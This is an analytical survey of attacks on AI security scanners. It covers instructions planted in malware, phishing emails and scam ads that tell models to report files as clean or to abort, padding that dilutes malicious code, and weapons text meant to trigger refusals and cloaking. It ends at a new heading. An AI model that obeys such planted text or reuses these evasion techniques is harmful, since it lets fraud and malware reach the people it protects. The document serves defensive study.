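In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded an unfinished malicious program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus engines. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an English text string in the code, in which the program's author told any AI model reading it to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware.

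Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis despite the injected message. Check Point's *AI Evasion* reports that the model in the company's own analysis system flagged the file and identified the attempted injection. The message was a direct order, which never worked in Pandey and Bhujang's test on security logs, so its failure is weak evidence of how the same models would handle a plausible pretext.

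The target is fairly clear, because the message is a request for a malware verdict. The Stack also reports that the variable holding it had an obscene name directed at AI. The motive is harder to establish, because Skynet printed the collected files to the screen instead of sending them to anyone, and set up resources it never used. Check Point Research could only speculate about whether the author wanted to evade a scanner, try out an idea or make a statement.

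A year later, similar text turned up in much more capable malware. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a Mac backdoor that can copy browser data and stored passwords and give its operator control of the machine. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, links the program to North Korea with high confidence. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026.

The program contains 38 fake system messages. Some claim that the session has expired, that memory or disk space has run out, or that operations keep failing, and others warn of security flaws. The markers around them imitate the ones an AI analysis tool might use to separate a file's contents from the tool's instructions. SentinelLABS concludes that the author wanted the model to abandon, shorten or refuse the analysis. Skynet's author asked for a clean verdict, but these messages would leave the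 tool with no verdict. That helps the attacker only if the product then fails open or an analyst gives up.

SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and did not test the messages on a model. VirusTotal's static engines still did not detect the program in late June, but that is not evidence that the messages worked, because such engines generally check a file for known patterns and do not follow instructions written in English.

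Later coverage presented the malware author's aim as an established effect. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the malware manipulates AI tools into misreading or aborting their analysis, "enabling data theft and system compromise". SentinelLABS had reported no such result. The malware can also steal data without fooling an AI model, since most victims have no AI tool examining their files.

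### Messages planted in phishing emails

The intended reader of text planted in a phishing email from August 2025 is much less certain. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) reports that the email warned recipients about an expiring password and led them to a fake Gmail page. Many emails contain both an HTML version, which the mail program displays, and a plain-text version, which few recipients see. The planted text was in the plain-text version and contained instructions to reason in many layers and give at least ten different perspectives.

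The researcher who analysed the email thought it likely, but not certain, that the text was an attack on a scanner. If so, it was a flooding request, meant to overload the model. The researcher also considered that the text might be noise to confuse ordinary filters, or a false flag. Apostol reports no test of the text's effect on a model, so both the target and the effect are inferences.

Other attackers have hidden instructions in the same place. Daniel Rapp of Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum that in some recent attacks the two versions of an email are completely different, and the invisible one contains a prompt injection. He was describing a danger to AI systems that read mail in general, including both assistants and scanners.

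In June 2026, Scholten and Filar described a more elaborate phishing campaign. The emails came from compromised business accounts and asked the recipient to review a shared document before it expired. A button in the email led through a Google address and a fake security check to a page that stole credentials. Below the button, the email had a long blank space, followed by a short passage in small grey letters and an unrelated customer-support conversation that the attacker had copied to make the email look like ordinary business.

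The grey passage imitates data that Microsoft's Edge browser might give an AI assistant about the user's open tabs. It is written in the first person, as though the assistant were explaining how it uses the data, and ends with a statement that the assistant ignores embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted a scanner to treat the passage as its own reasoning and overlook the phishing above it. That would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models attribute text to a source partly based on its style. Scholten and Filar also say the fake data could be a tag for tracking a phishing kit, or a marker for a later page to read.

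The passage could have ended up in the email by accident. It opens with a remark about what very old HTML editors skip, which reads like a request to someone writing the email's code. A phisher who used an AI assistant in Edge to build the email might have pasted part of that session into it. Nothing published so far rules this out, and it would explain why the text never mentions phishing, safety or a verdict.

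Sublime's scanner flagged the emails as malicious. There was plenty of other evidence, including the redirects, the copied conversation and a sender who had never written to the company before, but the scanner also treated the hidden passage as a warning sign. Planting such text therefore makes an email look more suspicious, because legitimate senders have little reason to include fake browser data.

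Attackers can also aim planted text at a system that reads the email after the security check. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on research that the security company Barracuda published on 7 October 2026. The phishing emails contained a password-protected attachment and its password. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or a stolen login. The emails also contained hidden instructions for the AI assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox. These instructions could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent.

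Barracuda often found such instructions in four places or forms:

- HTML comments
- text that the page's styling makes invisible
- Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols
- zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen

The sample in Barracuda's analysis came from a public-sector domain, had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and carried a trusted spam score. These details helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation, so such an email could reach the inbox even without the hidden text. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not report how often an assistant followed the hidden instructions. A misleading summary would still be a security problem, because some people will trust it as they would a scanner's verdict.

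### An advertisement written for an AI reviewer

The clearest attempt to get a benign verdict comes from an online scam. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyses a web page that the group first reported in December 2025. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and its button sent buyers to a shop on another site.

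The page's code contained 24 prompt injection attempts. In them, the attacker claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement and ordered the system to approve it. Because the text mentions advertising rules, the target was almost certainly an AI ad reviewer. Like a phishing filter, an ad reviewer decides whether to let a fraud reach the public, and it does so by reading content the attacker wrote.

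The attacker hid copies of the message in many ways. Some had zero-size letters, matched the background colour or sat far outside the visible page. Others were in HTML attributes, which hold settings for an element, or in the code of an image. Several repeated the instruction in other languages, and one was written to close the surrounding data structure and add a false "approved" result. A script also assembled some of the text after a delay, so a tool that inspected only the original source would not find it.

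Repeating a hidden instruction raises the chance that at least one copy gets through to the model. If each of 24 copies had an independent 10% chance, the chance for at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. But by the same calculation, a filter that recognised each copy only 10% of the time would find at least one on about 92% of such pages. Real copies are not independent, because a filter that misses one may miss all the similar ones. The attacker had labelled the techniques in the code as numbered layers, which suggests that the page came from a list of known tricks, perhaps one that an AI model had written.

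In a heading in its article, Unit 42 calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of an AI ad review, but it writes in the text below that it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use.

### How often planted text appears

Unit 42 also counted the injections it found on other websites and identified 22 techniques for hiding or wording them. The table shows the three most common entries in each of Unit 42's classifications.

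| What Unit 42 classified | Most common | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Irrelevant output (28.6%) | Destroying data (14.2%) | Getting past AI content moderation (9.5%) |
| Way of delivering the text | Visible text (37.8%) | HTML attributes (19.8%) | Elements that the browser does not display (16.9%) |
| Way of persuading the model | Social engineering (85.2%) | Breaking the data format (7.0%) | Several languages (2.1%) |

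(The description of Unit 42's chart gives 18.6% for HTML attributes, but only 19.8% brings the total to 100%.)

Most of this text was not meant to fool a scanner. The largest group tried to make a model produce nonsense, and some of those pages were ordinary personal sites. One fraudulent site, which imitated a betting company, had a visible line in its footer recommending the site as the only trusted source. Unit 42 classifies this as an attempt to influence search results and AI recommendations.

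The high share of social engineering fits Koide and colleagues' finding that pretexts work better than crude commands, but Unit 42's category is broader. It includes claims of special authority and false "developer modes" as well as stories about tests and compliance checks. The figure also reflects what attackers try, which may not be what works.

Unit 42 took the cases from its telemetry, the data that its company's products and systems collect. It does not say how many pages it examined or how many contained planted text, so 9.5% could mean a handful of cases or hundreds. The shares also depend on what its detection methods recognise. A vendor cannot use them to work out what proportion of phishing pages contain a message for a scanner.

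According to SecurityWeek, Google searched the public web archive Common Crawl for known prompt-injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. It found pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, search-engine tricks and harmless guidance, along with some malicious text. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although Google considered most of what it found unsophisticated.

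This is useful evidence of a trend on the open web, but it probably misses much of the text in phishing. Many phishing sites disappear within minutes, before an archive is likely to copy them, and the archive doesn't include emails. Searching for known patterns is also more likely to find well-known commands than a plausible note about a university exercise. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which suggests some people are sharing tools.

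Scholten and Filar report that nearly all the injections in Sublime's data seek a benign verdict. This is consistent with Unit 42's 9.5% because Sublime examines attacks on email inboxes, while Unit 42's collection includes jokes by website owners. Sublime has given one rough count, for emails padded with hidden harmless text. Its engineer Luke Wescott told IT Brew, in *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, that he had observed a few dozen unique cases in one week of May 2026, and that "we did not see it work".

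Counts of hidden instructions can also rise because senders are trying to evade keyword filters. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* describes a search rule that Microsoft used to find instructions written in invisible characters. The number of matches jumped on 9 February and stayed high on weekdays for three months. Microsoft's researchers read a sample of the emails and found no instructions to an AI model. The senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" to hide those words from keyword filters. This pattern accounted for about 96% of the matches, so reporting the raw count as prompt injection would have described a wave of attacks that did not exist.

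### Why successful evasions are hard to find

A security company can study the attacks it catches, but an attack that fools its scanner is recorded as harmless, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 phishing emails with planted text reach a scanner, which catches 900. It would have missed 60 of the other 100 even without the text, so the text changed 40 verdicts. Unless someone reported the missed emails, the company's researchers would see the 900 cases in which the text failed and none of the 40 in which it worked.

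User reports and later investigations will uncover some of the missed emails, but the planted text may not be why they were missed. An email may also have come from a respected domain or contained a convincing copied conversation. To find out, the company would have to remove the planted text and rescan the email several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. It would also need the versions of the model and prompt that made the original mistake. None of the published cases includes such a comparison.

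Vendors also sell protection against the threat they describe. Unit 42 lists four of its company's products near the top of its article, and Scholten and Filar's analysis begins by offering a demonstration. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025), an earlier article on attacks against AI tools, recommends the company's own email protection as a defence against prompt injection. Such companies have good reason to publicise a new kind of attack but little incentive to announce that it worked on their customers.

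Check Point Research and SentinelLABS published fingerprints of the files, and Unit 42 published web addresses, so other researchers can confirm that the material exists. But they can't check from outside how common it is in a vendor's traffic, or how the vendor's scanner performed on attacks that nobody noticed.

Commercial interest probably makes planted text seem more common and more advanced than it is, while the lack of data on missed attacks makes it seem less effective. A vendor could reduce both biases by publishing how many messages it scanned, how many contained planted text, and what it found when it rescanned those that customers later reported as phishing.

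## Burying malicious content and triggering refusals

A scanner can miss an attack even if planted instructions and claims don't affect its model. In dilution, the attacker pads the malicious content with harmless material, a method that also worked against several feature classifiers. In a refusal attack, the attacker adds text on a forbidden subject, such as weapons, so that the model's safety training or a separate content filter stops the analysis. The best evidence on both comes from malicious code, where an attacker can put almost anything in a comment without changing what the program does. Phishers also use dilution in emails.

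### How padding hides an attack

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A product that receives a longer file has to shorten it, split it or reject it. If the product keeps only the beginning, an attacker can put enough harmless text first to push the malicious part past the cut. The model may then correctly classify the text it received as harmless.

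ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), an article about attacks on AI code scanners, mentions a crude attempt to bury malicious code on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The main file of one malicious package repeated a chatbot's stock phrase of agreement tens of thousands of times before the harmful script. If the phrase takes five tokens, the fragments of text that models process, 40,000 repetitions come to 200,000 tokens, which would fill the context window of some models. A simple program can find and remove such repetition. Real library code makes better padding, because a scanner that discards it might also discard malicious code.

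Splitting the file avoids the cut, but the product then has to combine the results. Suppose it splits a file into 100 parts, and its model gives the one malicious part a score of 0.95 and each of the others 0.05. The average is 0.059, so a product that uses the average passes the file. A product that uses the highest score catches it, however much padding the attacker adds. The drawback is that every harmless part can now cause a false alarm. If the false positive rate is f for each part and errors are independent, the rate for a harmless file of n parts is:

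1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.1% and n = 100, this is 9.5%, far too high for a product that blocks files automatically.

A few malicious lines among thousands of ordinary ones may also have too little influence on the answer of a language model that receives the whole file at once, even though the model does not calculate an average like this.

### A newsletter and a novel in phishing emails

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime described two phishing emails padded this way. One was a fake cloud storage renewal notice that also contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter, which the attacker had copied in and set to font size zero. The other posed as a health insurance announcement and contained a passage from a romance novel in small letters almost the same colour as the background.

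Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but it fits dilution better because the hidden text neither gives a model instructions nor makes any claim about the email. They believe the attacker chose the newsletter because spam filters had already let it through. Commands of the kind reported in the news are rare in Sublime's data, at less than 1%.

Sublime's product flagged both emails. In the fake storage notice, it detected the imitated brand, urgent wording, suspicious links and a first-time sender. Bertiger and Wescott think rich enough padding could change a verdict when the other warning signs are weak, although Wescott told IT Brew they had not seen this happen.

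The intended target is also uncertain, because the same padding could work against either Sublime's AI analyst or a statistical spam filter. Bertiger and Wescott say the second email was aimed mainly at the AI analyst. But the AI analyst described the story as a way to evade spam filters, and spammers were adding harmless words to mislead statistical filters long before language models existed.

### Cloudflare's test on 100 scripts

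Cloudflare lets customers run scripts on its servers through a service called Workers. In March 2026, its researchers found a script there with thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes how they then tested whether such comments work.

The team took 100 scripts that Cloudflare had already blocked as malicious or abusive. Just over half were for phishing, and about a third were proxies, which relay internet traffic. The team inserted between one and 1,000 reassuring comments at random points in each script, then asked seven unnamed models (three flagship models and four faster, cheaper ones) whether each version was malicious. In an earlier test, comments at the top of short snippets had made most of the cheaper models more likely to judge the code malicious.

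The table shows the share of scripts that each model flagged. The averages are calculated from the other rows.

| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Flagship 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Flagship 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
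| Average | 68% | 67% | 75% |

Adding 20 comments reduced one model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. With 100 scripts, such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the average detection rate across all seven models hardly changed, and with 1,000 comments it rose.

Cloudflare puts more emphasis on the comments' share of the file. When comments made up less than 1% of a file, the models caught an average of 53.3% of the scripts, compared with 67.3% of the originals. When comments made up more than 25%, detection reached 98–99%. Cloudflare concludes that a few subtle reassurances make models more likely to judge a file harmless, while a large number reveal the attack.

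File size may explain much of this pattern. The next table shows average detection rates for scripts of different sizes.

| File size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

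Twenty comments make up a much smaller share of a 3 MB file than of a 50 KB file, so the versions with less than 1% comments must include many large scripts, which the models usually missed even without comments. The versions with more than 25% comments are probably mostly small scripts, which the models nearly always caught anyway.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Without comments, the models caught 17.6% of the scripts over 3 MB and about 91% of the rest. If large scripts make up a share w of a group and the comments have no effect, the expected detection rate is:

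0.176w + 0.91(1 − w)

In the full set, w is 0.33 and the formula gives 67%. If w were 0.52, it would give 53%, which matches the result for files with less than 1% comments. Cloudflare does not publish w for that group, but a value near one half is plausible. About 1,340 of the 4,072 valid verdicts on scripts with English comments probably concerned large scripts. If all of those were in the group with less than 1% comments, they would make up 53% of its 2,528 verdicts. Some large scripts with 1,000 comments were probably outside that group, so size may explain most of the drop but not all of it.

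Comparing scripts of similar size is fairer. Adding 20 reassuring comments lowered the detection rate from 17.6% to 12.3% among the largest scripts, but raised it from 94.1% to 99.0% among the smallest. Such comments may therefore help an attacker slightly in a large file, which is already hard to check, but make detection more likely in a short one.

### What file size does and does not explain

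The difference between small and large scripts is much greater than any average effect of the comments. Cloudflare's explanation is that part of a large script may not fit in the context window, and that even if it all fits, the surrounding library code may draw the model's attention away from the malicious lines.

The results for scripts over 3 MB cannot distinguish between these explanations. The largest context window in the test held about 2.8 MB, so no model received any of those scripts in full. Truncation is therefore a likely cause of the low detection rate, and the rate does not show that models overlook malicious lines they have received. Scripts between 1 and 3 MB would be more informative because some of the windows could hold them, but there were only ten.

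Cloudflare also compared different scripts instead of making the same script larger, so the large ones may have been harder to recognise for reasons other than size. For example, a model might reasonably classify an ordinary proxy as harmless even though it breaks Cloudflare's rules, and the published results do not show how many of the large scripts were proxies. A better test would add increasing amounts of the same library code to a small script, with the malicious part placed at the beginning, middle and end in turn.

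The lack of harmless scripts is another serious gap, because a model that called everything malicious would have scored 100%. The cheaper model that started at 90% had a context window that held only about 376 KB. Even if it caught all 67 smaller scripts, it must have flagged at least 23 of the 33 large ones after receiving no more than about an eighth of each. The malicious parts may have come early, or the model may have tended to flag most code. If it did, the original 90% overstated its ability to detect malicious scripts, and the fall to 67% is harder to interpret.

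For the same reason, the 99% detection rate does not show that a scanner can safely treat a large number of comments as a sign of fraud. Some harmless projects also contain long notes for AI tools. Cloudflare acknowledges this danger and recommends comparing the comments with what the code does.

With 1,000 comments, two of the flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. Cloudflare left malformed answers out of its analysis by comment share, so those percentages describe only valid answers. In a hypothetical case where 10% of answers were unusable and the product let those scripts through, a 99% detection rate among valid answers would mean it caught only about 89% of all the scripts.

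The published counts are also inconsistent. Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls, but 100 scripts in 23 versions and seven models make 16,100. It also counts 789 valid verdicts on the original scripts, although seven models could have given at most 700. Both figures would fit eight models, so the published results may omit one. The discrepancy makes differences of a few percentage points less reliable, but it does not overturn the finding about file size. Because Cloudflare does not name the models, outsiders cannot repeat the test on them.

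Cloudflare recommends stripping comments from the code before the model reads it. This would remove most of the reassurances but do little against padding made of working library code.

### How forbidden text stops an analysis

Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons. Many providers also run a separate filter on the model's inputs and outputs. Either safeguard can mistake a file that contains forbidden material for a person asking for it. An attacker can exploit this by putting such a request in a comment in the malware's code. The comment doesn't change how the malware runs, but it may prevent the scanner from producing a verdict.

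In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) of the security company JFrog tested this on a real sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages and steals developers' credentials. The file began with text resembling classified documents about weapon systems, followed by the disguised malicious code. Cohen gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them.

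| Model | How Cohen used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every setup tested | Blocked |
| Gemini | Through its programming interface | Blocked |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Several setups | Found the malware and the planted text |

In the blocked cases, Cohen could see part of the model's answer before the filter removed it. The answer had already identified the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text too. A more capable model would not necessarily help, because the filter discards its answer. Gemini's results also show that testing a model in a chatbot does not reliably predict how it will behave inside a product.

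Cohen does not report a comparison with the same file without the planted text. He notes that providers' filters may also look for malware, so the malicious code could have caused some of the blocks. He tested only one file and does not say how many trials he ran. The test is good evidence that a filter can interrupt the analysis of real malware, but weaker evidence that the weapons text was the cause. He also did not test a finished security product, whose vendor might use other filter settings or send the file to a second check.

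Removing the first lines of a file would not be a complete defence. Cohen points out that a tool that reads a file in order may stop when it reaches forbidden text at the top, but a filter that checks the whole input can react to that text wherever it appears.

Even if a product ignored the refusal, its other checks could still have flagged Cohen's sample. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data to programming tools, yet it ran a script during installation and decoded a large block of hidden code. The attacker's comments don't affect rules that look for such behaviour.

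### Attacks on Python packages in June 2026

In the same month, similar text turned up on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. SC Media reports that the security company Socket found 37 malicious files in 19 packages, in a campaign aimed at bioinformatics software. The packages downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used it to steal passwords, keys and access tokens from developers' computers. A second wave followed on 8 June. SecurityWeek cites the security company StepSecurity, which counted at least 29 affected packages.

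According to The Hacker News (2026), some of the packages started the attack from a file that Python runs whenever a program imports the package. The text aimed at AI scanners was at the top of the JavaScript that did the stealing. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket's description of a long comment that combined fake system instructions with material likely to violate a model's safety policy. Schneier says this material concerned nuclear and biological weapons. Socket thought the comment could make a scanner refuse, become confused or reach a verdict too early, but only in "weak pipelines" that do not clearly separate the file from the scanner's instructions.

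ESET adds that StepSecurity found a prompt in the campaign that told models to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. The attackers were therefore trying both to prevent a verdict and to get a false one. These aims can conflict, because a model that refuses will not call the package clean. But an attacker who does not know which scanner will read the file may hope that each text works on a different scanner.

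None of these accounts identifies a scanner that failed because of the planted text. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that the company quarantined six packages from the second wave within 30 minutes of release. If those six also contained the planted text, it did not protect them for long. The report calls their upload through Bun, instead of the usual Python tools, an immediate red flag.

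Harmless bioinformatics packages may also mention dangerous viruses or toxins, so a filter that reacts to such terms could refuse to analyse legitimate research software. A product that failed closed would then delay some of that software, so vendors need to measure refusals on harmless files as well as malicious ones.

### GuardBreaker

In September 2026, ESET reported that UAC-0099, a group it describes as aligned with Russia, had used the same idea against a target in Ukraine. The group put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a comment in a script. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that downloads further malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

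ESET infers that the group expected its target to have an AI system among its defences. The inference is plausible because a comment about nuclear weapons has no other use in such a script, and in other recent attacks the group's malware checked for tools that malware analysts use. But the group may simply have added the comment as an easy precaution, without knowing anything about the target's scanner. ESET does not claim that the comment caused any scanner to refuse or helped the attack succeed.

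Other tricks could also leave a scanner with an incomplete analysis. @IT (2026) lists several that ESET considers possible:

- an oddly structured file that the scanner shortens or reads only in part
- malicious code that looks like confidential data
- a file format that only the attacker's own tools can process
- content that makes an AI agent ask for human review, which gives the attacker time while the file waits

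ESET also warns that attackers could run malware through the scanner itself by hijacking the external tools an agent uses to unpack files. ESET does not report having observed any of these attacks.

### How common and effective these techniques are

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) surveys malware containing text meant to influence AI analysis, including false claims, instructions, and text meant to stop the analysis. Fetterman writes for Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, which found 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026.

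The oldest family, FRUITSHELL, is a small script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI tools that they do not need to analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, although the file contains no code for doing so. Over the next 15 months, Talos found an identical comment in nine other scripts by at least four different attackers. Copying a comment takes no skill, so its spread is not evidence that it works. The identical wording makes those scripts easy to find with a text search.

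Talos searches for this kind of language, so the 84 samples, like Unit 42's figures, are weak evidence of how common the technique is overall.

In Talos's tests, the most successful techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, so the average across all techniques is presumably lower. The figure is not directly comparable with the rates of false clean verdicts in other studies, because an outcome in the attacker's favour could also include a refusal or an incomplete analysis.

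Fetterman is too optimistic in arguing that such text is always detectable because it has to be in plain language. The scam advertisement that Unit 42 analysed assembled some of its messages with a script after a delay, and Barracuda found encoded instructions. Padding is even harder to recognise by its wording, since it can consist entirely of genuine newsletters or library code. A search for planted text will also flag some harmless files, such as security researchers' examples.

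Even so, searching for planted text can make it less worthwhile to attackers. Suppose a scanner normally misses 10% of malicious files, and planted text gets 35% of the others through as well. The attacker's success rate rises from 10% to 41.5%. If a separate search finds a share d of the files with planted text and the product blocks them, the rate becomes:

0.415 × (1 − d)

This falls below the original 10% once the search finds about 76% of those files. Beyond that point, the attacker would do better to leave the text out. (Apart from the 35%, these numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the search works equally well on files the scanner would miss and files it would catch.)

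## False evidence outside the page

A scanner can reason correctly from its evidence and still judge a phishing page safe, because the attacker may have supplied that evidence. The phishing site can send the scanner a harmless page. Attackers can also plant false information in the websites and databases the scanner consults, or get falsely labeled examples into its training data. Resistance to hidden instructions does little to stop these attacks, because they can work without such instructions.

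### How a phishing site recognises a scanner

Cloaking can happen on the attacker's server or in the visitor's browser. The server can check the visitor's network address and the user agent, a line of text that identifies the browser and operating system. A script in the page can check more, such as whether the mouse moves, but anyone who downloads the page can study the script.

Zhang, Oest and colleagues (2021), in *CrawlPhish*, looked for scripted cloaking on 112,005 phishing sites from 2018 and 2019. Their program ran the branches of each script regardless of the conditions the attacker had set, then compared the resulting pages. It found cloaking on 31% of the sites, and the share rose from 23% in 2018 to 34% in 2019. The scripts relied on three kinds of evidence:

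- human actions, such as moving the mouse, clicking a button or answering a pop-up
- browser details, such as cookies, the user agent or the page the visitor came from
- the habits of crawlers, which often leave quickly and do not return if the first visit shows nothing

The team then built 150 imitation PayPal phishing sites, each cloaked behind a notification request, a fake CAPTCHA or a check for mouse movement. They reported the addresses to Google Safe Browsing, PhishTank and four other organisations, and watched Chrome, Opera and Edge for a week. Only Edge blocked any of them. It blocked 21 of the 50 sites with a fake CAPTCHA, and only because their disguised scripts resembled malware. The test included no uncloaked sites, so some of the misses may have had causes other than the cloaking.

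Except for the notification request, these checks kept out few human visitors. When 879 people opened harmless pages with the same checks, everyone got past the mouse check and 98% got past the fake CAPTCHA, but only 43% got past the notification request.

### Newer figures on cloaking

Server-side cloaking is easiest to study in phishing kits, because a kit contains the server's code. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. It found that 46% blocked listed network addresses, 34% checked the user agent, and 22% had no evasion. About a quarter looked up the visitor's internet provider, and one of them turned away visitors whose provider had "University" in its name. The blocklists of 412 kits included Google addresses. Because 126 kits contained an identical set of blocking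 files, a vendor that collects kits can easily find out whether its scanners are on the most common lists.

*Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (Nahapetyan, Khare and colleagues, 2025) sorted 434,050 phishing pages into 11,377 clusters by what their scripts did. Scripts in 80% of the clusters collected basic browser details, but many legitimate sites do this too, so the figure doesn't measure how common cloaking is. Checks for mouse movement were among the rarest techniques, although the attacker lost no visitors to them in the 2021 test. The study's crawler used a network that address databases list as educational. Kits that block universities would have blocked it, so the study may undercount kits that cloak on the server.

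Cloaking also makes live phishing sites look dead. *TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports on 111 suspicious addresses received while its detector was in use. Of the 71 that were still online, 18 blocked a standard automated browser but worked for people. The paper also cites a collection of 15.7 million phishing addresses in which 61% returned an error to crawlers or did not respond. If the small sample is typical, many of those sites were still collecting passwords, although researchers often attribute such failures to the short life of phishing sites.

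### Different pages for AI visitors

Some tests have shown false content only to AI tools. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes an experiment with five fictional candidates for a fictional job. One candidate's web page showed an inflated résumé to AI visitors, which the server recognised by their user agent alone. OpenAI's Atlas browser gave this candidate 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When the researchers gave the model the résumé that people would see, she got 26 points and came last.

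SPLX sells AI security products and reports only one ranking for each version. Atlas was also not acting as a security scanner. But the mechanism is so simple that a scanner with a recognisable user agent would be just as vulnerable.

A website can still detect an AI visitor that changes its user agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a classifier that told six AI agent frameworks apart from ordinary crawlers and people with 100% accuracy. It used request timing, details of the encrypted connection, request headers and behaviour on the page. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that stealth settings made two tools look more suspicious in some bot checks, possibly because the altered browser properties were no longer consistent with each other.

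The perfect score was measured on a test site with a known set of agents, so a phisher would probably do worse. But a phisher can tolerate many mistakes, since they lose little by turning away a few real victims.

### Visiting as a victim would

The obvious reply is to make the scanner's visit resemble a victim's. Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025), in *PhishParrot*, do this in four steps:

1. The system makes a simple first visit and records the domain's registration, the network traffic and the page's HTML.
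2. It searches a database of earlier visits for similar sites, and selects five visits that reached phishing content and five that failed.
3. A language model uses these examples to suggest a browser, a country and a type of network, such as a home or mobile connection.
4. The system visits again with that profile and passes the result to a phishing detector.

The team tested this on 32,487 suspicious addresses in March 2025. The table gives the results for ChatPhishDetector, a language-model scanner that receives the HTML and a screenshot.

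| How the system visited | Accuracy | Phishing caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated browser in a US data centre | 58.9% | 61.9% | 47.6% |
| Random user profile | 64.4% | 68.0% | 41.9% |
| Profile chosen by PhishParrot | 92.7% | 95.0% | 10.4% |

Choosing a profile at random helped only slightly, so a vendor gains little by varying its networks and devices without considering whom the phisher is targeting. More than half of PhishParrot's suggestions were home connections in Japan, which a US data centre cannot imitate.

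Cloaking does not explain the whole improvement. It should make a phishing site look harmless, but it doesn't explain why the detector flagged nearly half of the harmless sites. Perhaps the detector treated error pages and bot checks as suspicious. Some of the "harmless" sites may also have been phishing sites, because the team labeled a site as phishing only if at least five VirusTotal engines flagged it. A phishing site that cloaked itself from those engines would have been labeled harmless.

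A scanner with a fitting profile can still fail a check that requires the visitor to act. In Zhang and colleagues' TraceScope, an AI agent works through the page like a motivated victim, solving simple puzzles and entering invented personal details. A second agent then judges the site from the recording alone. On 241 phishing and 467 harmless sites, TraceScope reached a precision of 94% and caught 78% of the phishing, which implies about 12 false alarms, or 2.6% of the harmless sites. The team intends it for pages that another check has already marked as suspicious. An attacker who notices the same invented details twice can recognise the agent and block it.

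Blocking pages just because they have a bot check would cause roughly 100,000 false alarms per million ordinary pages. *Broken Gates* (2026) found one of four common bot-check services on 35,786 of 350,174 ordinary landing pages, or about 10%. The share is probably higher among login pages, where sites have more reason to use bot checks.

The surest way to analyse the page the victim sees is to do it in the victim's browser, as Chrome does with Gemini Nano. *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) proposes a similar design and notes that the address and content need not go to another company. A product could also compare the page in the browser with the copy its server received, and investigate large differences. Legitimate sites vary by country, language and login, so a difference alone does not justify blocking a page. An email gateway cannot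 wait for evidence from the browser because it has to decide before anyone clicks.

### Reputation that an attacker can plant

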